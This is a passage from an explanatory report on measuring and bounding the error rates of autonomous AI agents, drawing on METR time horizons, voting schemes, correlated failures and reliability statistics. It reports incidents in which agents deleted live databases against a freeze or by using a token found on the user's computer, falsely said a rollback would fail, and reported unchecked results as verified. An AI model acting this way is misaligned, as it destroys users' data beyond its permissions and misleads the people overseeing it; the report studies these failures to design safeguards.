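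The formula also treats every error as final, but in many tasks an agent can notice that a step failed and try something else. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read samples of failed attempts by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its own errors, 99% reliability per step has the effect of 99.9%, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. An agent can easily repair a program that fails a test, but not a deleted record if it can't reach the backups, so pⁿ is a better guide to the company's risky actions than to programming.

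### Measuring the length of a task in human time

Many long tasks don't divide into steps that can be counted in advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest was a matter of seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest would take a person many hours. They timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks and had each AI model attempt every task about eight times. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

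**probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, doubled at almost the same rate but was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

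The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The database company's 10,000 jobs are likewise 10,000 short tasks, so an agent with a horizon of a week could still lose data in one of them.

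A model with a two-hour horizon can also have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for this update. The gains were much weaker where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows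 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How far to trust a time horizon

The trend is better established than any single model's horizon. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It estimated the horizon of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks and to a test that the best models had nearly saturated. By May 2026, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update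 should reduce this problem.

The human times may also contain errors, because METR averages only successful attempts and relies on estimates for some tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks can shift the doubling time further. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

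METR measures a task by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A company that measures its tasks by how long its own experienced staff take will therefore expect too much of an agent.

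Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI system either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

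The most serious criticism is that real work is messier than METR's tasks, which mostly have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published for agents in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's latest 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons itself, so part of the gap may come from converting benchmark scores into horizons.

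OpenAI's data in *Research acceleration* (2026) also include a more favorable figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, although they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. If the 46% and the 12 minutes describe the same mix of work, length explains only part of the failures, because agents must also fail many short tasks. Some of those tasks may be unclear or impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This hardly weakens the criticism for someone deciding what to delegate, since real requests also include unclear and impossible tasks.

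### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

A company that lets an agent act alone usually needs far better than 50% or 80% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. The result would also be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 1 task in 100 had a broken scoring program that rejected right answers, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but a growth rate doesn't show how long a task an agent can complete at high reliability today.

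Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to calculate the missing figures. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it hasn't failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of human working time is the same throughout the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

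This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps, so the same logarithms give the other horizons:

**horizon at success rate s = 50% horizon × ln s ÷ ln 0.5**

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, and making up that loss takes 3.3 doublings. That is about two years if horizons double every seven months, or one year if they double every 3.6 months.

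Ord's curve fitted Kwa and colleagues' data about as well as their own curve did, with one fewer adjustable number. Ord suggested that it fits because long tasks consist of many parts, failing any part fails the whole task, and agents seldom recover. He said this explanation needed formal testing.

The measured 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate predicts that they would be about three times shorter. For GPT-5, METR's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, while Ord's formula gives 44 minutes. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" in a post quoted by Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and concluding that the rate falls as a task goes on.

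Zhao also describes an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to the data. This is a standard curve from the study of failures, and it lets the hazard rise or fall over time:

**probability of success = e^(−(t ÷ c)^κ)**

Here c sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when κ is 1 and falls when κ is below 1. Hamilton got κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

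If two agents have the same 50% horizon, one with a falling hazard fails more often on short tasks than one without, so it is a worse choice for a company that needs high reliability. The table shows what three curves imply for GPT-5. All three pass through its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the last two also pass through its 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
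|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| METR's curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The last two curves agree exactly on everything METR published about GPT-5's horizon, yet they differ by a factor of two at 99% and almost four at 99.9%. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the same problem would arise for a model with a horizon of a week. The 99% point on a curve of this kind is therefore not a sound basis for setting a limit on an agent's autonomy.

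### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

If Ord's revised view were true of individual tasks, a company could relax its supervision once an agent had got through the early part of a job. Zhao proved that time-horizon curves can't support that conclusion.

Each curve is hard to interpret because it combines many different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are fragile, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task. Across both kinds together, success drops by 25% between the shortest tasks and 10-minute ones, but by only about 1% between 70-minute and 80-minute ones, because at those lengths the agent fails nearly all the fragile tasks and almost all its remaining successes are on easy ones. Anyone who saw only the combined curve would think the agent became less likely to fail as it went along.

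Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and raises it for people too. Human testers succeeded on half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long and on more than 20% of those that were 12 hours long, where a constant hazard predicts 6%. The testers may be better than agents at correcting mistakes, or the group may have included people of different ability.

Zhao made the point exact. In his model, a task has a difficulty Z, and the agent completes it with probability

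**e^(−Z × (t ÷ c)^k)**

where k is above 1 if the hazard rises within a task and below 1 if it falls. Zhao showed that METR's curve with steepness β fits any value of k from β upwards, given a suitable spread of difficulties. So when β is below 1, a falling, constant or rising hazard can all produce exactly the same curve, and no amount of extra data of the same kind would separate them. There is a quick way to check: β is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. GPT-5's is less than a fifth.

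Running each task more than once adds the missing information, because it shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a longer length:

**2^(1/k) × t**

If the hazard is constant, a system is as likely to succeed twice at one-hour tasks as once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises over the task (k = 2), two successes at one-hour tasks are as likely as one success at a task of 1 hour 25 minutes. If it falls (k = 0.5), they are as likely as one success at a four-hour task. A company that has already repeated its test jobs to measure pass^k can make the same comparison, as long as the jobs vary enough in length.

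Zhao applied this to METR's published runs and found no model whose results clearly pointed to a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, they did so for three of the five leading models that Zhao could check using runs launched at different times, but for none of ten when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. These results assume that repeated runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. The data cannot confirm either assumption.

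Even a clear result could mean either that agents become more error-prone as they work or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for AI from the start. Telling these apart requires an experiment that uses the same task at several lengths.

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment with a deliberately simple task. They gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model had both the facts and the plan, so any failure was in carrying out the plan. Most models were perfect on the first turn, but even the best open model tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first.

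Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To test whether the models' own errors also contributed, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a later turn. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still affected them.

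That is a direct observation of a rising hazard. Newer models may not have this weakness. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering, past errors no longer made them less accurate, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Adding numbers is also very different from maintaining a database. Still, the company can easily start every job in a fresh session, so that a mistake in one job can't affect the next. It can also check its logs to see whether errors cluster late in the longer jobs.

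### A million steps without an error

At 99.8% reliability per step, an agent would make about 2,100 errors on average in a million steps, and its chance of making none would be effectively zero. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues nevertheless describe a method that completed a task of that length without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model.

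The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers handled each move separately. In a fresh call, they gave the model the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and the model returned a move and the resulting position. The system repeated this call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be mistaken.

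If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, then with a required lead of k votes

**chance that the wrong answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))^k)**

If each vote is right 99.8% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the chance of choosing a wrong answer at any one step is about 1 in 124 million. The chance of any error over the whole puzzle is less than 1%. Raising the lead to four would make errors about 500 times rarer, so the number of votes needed per step grows slowly as tasks get longer.

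The puzzle was unusually well suited to this. The researchers supplied the rule for solving it, so the model didn't have to plan. Because a few lines of text described the position completely, each call could ignore the history and any errors in it. Every step had exactly one right answer, which let a program count identical votes. Most of the model's errors were random, so asking again usually produced the right move.

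The database agent's work meets some of these conditions. The company could split a job into single actions and take a vote among several drafts of each. But a request such as "remove the inactive accounts" may not define "inactive", and most of the drafts may then contain the same wrong guess. If that happened in 1 action in 10,000, voting would leave the error rate at about 1 in 10,000, however many drafts the company paid for.

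### Which calculation to use

The choice depends on what the company wants to decide:

| Decision | Basis |
|---|---|
| How many harmful errors to expect in a year | Measured error rate per risky action × number of actions |
| What share of jobs will be free of errors | pⁿ, checked against complete jobs in case errors cluster |
| Whether a new kind of software project is worth trying with an agent | 50% time horizon, allowing for an error of several times in either direction |
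| Which longer tasks to hand over when someone will review the result | Success rates on the company's own tasks, grouped by length |
| Whether an agent can do a task alone at 99% or better | Direct tests of that task |
| Whether to split a long job into parts | Error rates early and late in the same job |

Time horizons are most useful for planning, because they show roughly what kinds of project may become feasible over the next year. They are a poor basis for ending the requirement for the administrator's approval. METR counts a task as failed when the agent's result isn't good enough, and most such failures destroy nothing. An agent can also pass a task but delete a few rows that the scoring program never checks. Even if the agent's horizon doubled, the company should still expect 20 errors a year until tests showed that the agent's error rate on risky actions had fallen below one in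 10,000.

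## Estimating how many errors are caught and undone

The database agent can err once in 10,000 risky actions and still meet the company's target of one unrecovered loss in 100,000 if checks and backups stop or reverse 90% of its errors. The company now has to find out whether its checks and backups are that effective.

### Measuring the two shares

Let c be the share of errors that checks stop before the action runs, and u the share of the remaining errors that staff notice and fully reverse afterwards. Then

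**permitted error rate = target rate ÷ ((1 − c) × (1 − u))**

With c at 60% and u at 75%, a tenth of all errors do lasting harm, so a target of 10⁻⁵ permits an error rate of 10⁻⁴. If the company ends approvals without adding another check, c falls to zero and u has to reach 90% to permit the same error rate.

The company can estimate c from the known errors it plants in the administrator's approval queue. It shouldn't assume c is high. Anthropic compared human reviewers with the automated check that it made the default in most versions of its coding agent in August 2026. According to the website Hyrax, the reviewers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check stopped 89%. The reviewers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the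 agent's permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many errors users miss.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product. An administrator who knows the database may catch more errors, but this one approves about 800 actions every working day. At a catch rate of 13.6%, approvals would stop fewer than three of the agent's 20 errors a year. That would prevent at most $54,000 of losses, while the approvals cost about $83,000 in staff time.

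Estimating u requires a recovery drill in which staff find the planted errors that got past the checks, restore the data and compare it with the original. The drill should test whether staff notice errors in time, because a backup kept for 30 days can't reverse a wrong deletion that a customer reports after six months. If staff notice 80% of errors in time and backups can reverse 95% of those, u is 76%.

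Suppose the company replaces the administrator with a program that blocks any deletion matching more customers than the job should affect. The company plants 200 realistic errors. The program stops 120, and staff notice and fully reverse 64 of the other 80. The remaining 16 errors, or 8%, would have done lasting harm. At that share, the agent's error rate could be as high as 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. But with only 200 planted errors, the true share could plausibly be between 5% and 13%, so the company can't yet be confident that it is below 10%.

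### Reversible, costly and irreversible actions

A single value of u hides large differences between actions. The company can sort the agent's risky actions into three classes:

| Class | What it takes to undo an error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | One quick step that restores the earlier state exactly | Overwriting an address when the system keeps the old one; a deletion that takes effect only after 48 hours |
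| Costly to reverse | Hours of work, an outage or the loss of recent changes | Merging two customers who then place new orders; deleting a table that staff must restore from last night's backup |
| Irreversible | Nothing restores the earlier state | Deleting the only copy of a record; sending one customer's data to another |

An error in a reversible action costs almost nothing if someone notices it in time. If the error is expensive to reverse, the company should count the cost of recovery as the error's consequence. For example, if untangling a wrong merge takes $2,000 of staff time, ten such errors cost as much as one unrecovered loss of $20,000. For irreversible actions u is zero, so only a check before the action can help.

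Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to keep approving each one. If they make up 1% of the agent's risky actions, there are 2,000 a year, and approving them takes about 17 hours in total. An administrator who sees eight requests a day is also likely to read them more carefully than one who sees 800. In the sample where Anthropic judged 0.8% of agents' actions irreversible, 73% of all actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These figures don't measure how many errors those people and safeguards stop.

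### Whether agents catch their own errors

An agent that noticed and repaired its own mistakes would reduce the company's dependence on other checks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such repairs in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified where the fault entered, whether anything later contradicted it, and what the agents did about it.

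Faults typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. Most were wrong decisions or invented facts. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

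An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response completely removed the fault, though four removed part of it. Typically the agents replanned their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the earlier one, then got stuck again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it. The database company faces the same problem if it restores the deleted records and then reruns the job with the same ambiguous request.

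These percentages can't be used to estimate c because the sample contains only failures. A run in which an agent repaired its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and no people reviewed its annotations to see whether they agreed. In the runs that already had a human label for where the fault entered, Claude's label was within one step of it 59% of the time. The runs were not a random sample and covered only question answering and programming in closed test environments. None changed a shared or outside system, so they provide no evidence about undoing a real deletion.

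The study is more useful for choosing checks. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of the runs, but nobody has rerun them with such a reviewer. For the database agent, that evidence might be a count showing that 4,000 customers match when the job should affect 12.

### Two deletions and their safeguards

When the Replit agent deleted SaaStr's live database in July 2025, the project was under a "code and action freeze". According to Fortune (2025), the founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Nothing in the system enforced the freeze. Replit had not separated the development database from the live one, so the agent could reach the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

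The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. As The Stack points out, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had trusted the agent, the data would have stayed lost even though a rollback could restore it. Afterwards, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

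Railway, the company that hosted the database in the PocketOS case of April 2026, delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and sent a delete command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access.

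PocketOS's founder said the company's backups were on the same storage volume as its live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway says the command made those backups appear unavailable. Railway restored all the data from separate offsite copies it keeps for disasters. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

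Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same interface earlier that month. An employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the recovery window covered only deletions made through the website. The offsite copies also had limits. When a customer who had accidentally dropped data inside a database asked for the same recovery as PocketOS, staff replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the two situations were very different.

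Whether a deletion can be undone therefore depends on the route the command takes and the layer of the system it reaches. Neither SaaStr nor PocketOS could have estimated u reliably beforehand, because both relied on protection that didn't apply and recovered through a copy they hadn't known they could count on. A drill has to use the agent's own credentials and interface, since a test through the website would have shown PocketOS's data to be well protected.

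### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

If two checks each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, only 0.01% of errors (1% of 1%) get past both. That share will be higher if some errors get past both checks for the same reason. For example, a request to remove "inactive" accounts might mislead the agent, the model that reviews its plan and the person who reads the summary. An error caused by an out-of-date customer list would get past any check that relies on the same list.

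Engineers call this common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate its effect is to split each check's misses into a shared part and a separate part. If each check misses a share q of errors, and a fraction β of those misses have a shared cause that defeats both checks, then

**share that both miss = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²**

If q is 1% and β is 0.1, the shared part is 0.1% and the separate part is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The two checks together miss about 0.11% of errors, almost 11 times the 0.01% you get by multiplying their miss rates.

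| Fraction of misses with a shared cause | Share of errors that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% |

A third check with the same shared weakness would remove nearly all of the separate part but leave the shared 0.1%. Reducing the shared part requires a check that works differently. A limit on the number of rows a command may delete doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of "inactive", and a backup that the agent can't reach still works when every reader has misunderstood the request.

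Misses can also overlap because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 5% of errors are subtle, and each check misses a fifth of the subtle ones and catches all the rest. Each check then misses 1% of errors overall, but 0.2% of errors get past both. That is 20 times the 0.01% expected if misses were independent overall, even though the two checks work separately on each error.

### Programs and models that share mistakes

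Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote on the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, working separately from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million cases.

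Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In some cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, including programs from both universities. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

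Knight and Leveson studied one small program and warned that the result might not extend to others. They concluded that voting might help less than the theory predicts, not that it was useless. A repeat with AI coding agents supports both points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents from several companies and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points, even though different agents had written them in different programming languages.

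Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The gain was less general than that average suggests, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would allow. The figure was 24% when one model had written all five.

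Language models share mistakes on questions as well as in code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Buying the best available model from a second supplier therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

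This matters most when a reviewing model works out its own answer and approves the agent's if the two match. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

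Multiple-choice tests don't show how often a reviewing model would approve a bad deletion, which may be easier to recognise than a wrong legal answer. The company has to measure that itself, on the errors its other safeguards miss. Suppose it adds a second model as a reviewer, and the model stops 75% of the 200 planted errors when tested alone. If its misses were independent of the other safeguards' misses, it would leave four of the 16 errors that got past the program and the staff. The agent could then err five times in 10,000 actions. If the reviewer actually stops eight of the 16, the permitted rate is half that.

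## Showing that failures are rare enough

The company now has to show that its agent errs in no more than one in 10,000 risky actions, the highest rate it can allow if its safeguards stop or reverse nine in ten errors. A hundred actions without an error would be weak evidence, because an agent with ten times that error rate would still complete all hundred without an error about 90% of the time.

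### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's true error rate, and suppose its errors are independent. The chance of n actions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If a test of n trials produces no failures, it supports a failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, because a system with a rate of 3/n or more would pass at most one such test in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7.

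To support an error rate below one in 10,000 risky actions, the company needs 30,000 error-free risky actions, which means running 1,500 different jobs. Its earlier consistency test included 28,000 risky actions, but they came from only 200 jobs run seven times each, so the test provides little evidence about other jobs. Counting whole jobs also avoids the assumption that errors within a job are independent. If 1,500 randomly chosen jobs are all error-free, that supports a failure rate below one job in 500.

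The company also has to allow for uncertainty about its safeguards, because after its recovery drill it still could not rule out that as many as 13% of errors do lasting harm. At that rate, the agent could make only one error in 13,000 actions and still meet the target of one unrecovered loss in 100,000. Showing that errors are that rare would take 39,000 actions without an error. Testing the target directly would take 300,000 actions without an unrecovered loss, which is 18 months of the agent's normal work.

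By the rule of three, it takes three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show that the failure rate is within aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A thousand airplanes flying day and night would need more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

### How one failure changes the result

Suppose the agent makes one error during the test. The company then has to ask how high the true rate could be if the test produced at most one error. With m as the expected number of errors (n × p), that probability is

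**e^(−m) × (1 + m)**

It falls to 5% when m is 4.74, so 4.74 replaces the 3 in the rule. The same method gives the length of test needed when there are more errors:

| Errors in the test | Upper limit on the error rate | Actions needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 47,400 | 2,370 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 63,000 | 3,150 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 105,000 | 5,250 |

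After one error in 30,000 actions, the company can't rule out an error rate as high as about 1.6 in 10,000, which is above the permitted 1 in 10,000. This doesn't show that the agent is too unreliable, because an agent exactly at the permitted rate would average three errors in that many actions.

Good agents often fail a test that allows no errors. An agent that errs half as often as permitted has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 actions without an error, and one that errs a tenth as often as permitted has a 74% chance. If the test instead ran for 105,000 actions and allowed five errors, the first agent would pass 57% of the time, and the risk of accepting a bad agent would be the same.

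The company has to set the length of the test and the number of errors it will allow before testing starts. If it adjusts the agent's instructions after every failed test and tries again, an agent whose error rate stays at one in 10,000 has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running nonstop, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

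Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether developers could shorten testing by removing bugs as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Running several separately written versions doesn't avoid the problem either, because testers have to show how rarely the versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Anyone who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand.

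The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if the software handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers would expect to wait 16 days for a failure. The database agent is closer to this case than flight software is, since the company can run many agents at once on copies of its database. The limits on its testing are the supply of realistic jobs and the cost of checking the results.

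Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. They calculated the chance that it will run for a further time t as

**t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

The chance of another failure-free run as long as the first is therefore one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a million more is about 0.1%.

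Debugging has diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers tend to find the most troublesome faults first, and the rest rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

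These arguments apply to extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli considered failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour moderate, and Littlewood and Strigini thought that accurate predictions were often possible for modest goals. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is sometimes possible and useful, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing could practically show that the database company's system meets its target, but not a target a thousand times stricter.

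### The same problem in driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

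That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, questions the choice of a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would probably be made up of cars already in public use, so the evidence would come after the decision to release them. Waymo has likewise gathered much of its mileage while carrying passengers.

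### Adding other kinds of evidence

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what people already know. Littlewood and Strigini represent prior belief as a number of failures in an imaginary earlier period of testing, and add the new results to it. Suppose the company judges its experience with the agent's previous version equivalent to 20,000 clean actions. It then needs only 10,000 more to reach 30,000. If it judges that experience equivalent to only 10,000, it needs 20,000 more.

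The company has to justify whichever figure it picks, and a good track record is weaker evidence than people may expect. If a development method has succeeded in all ten previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, which is far too high for a claim of extreme reliability.

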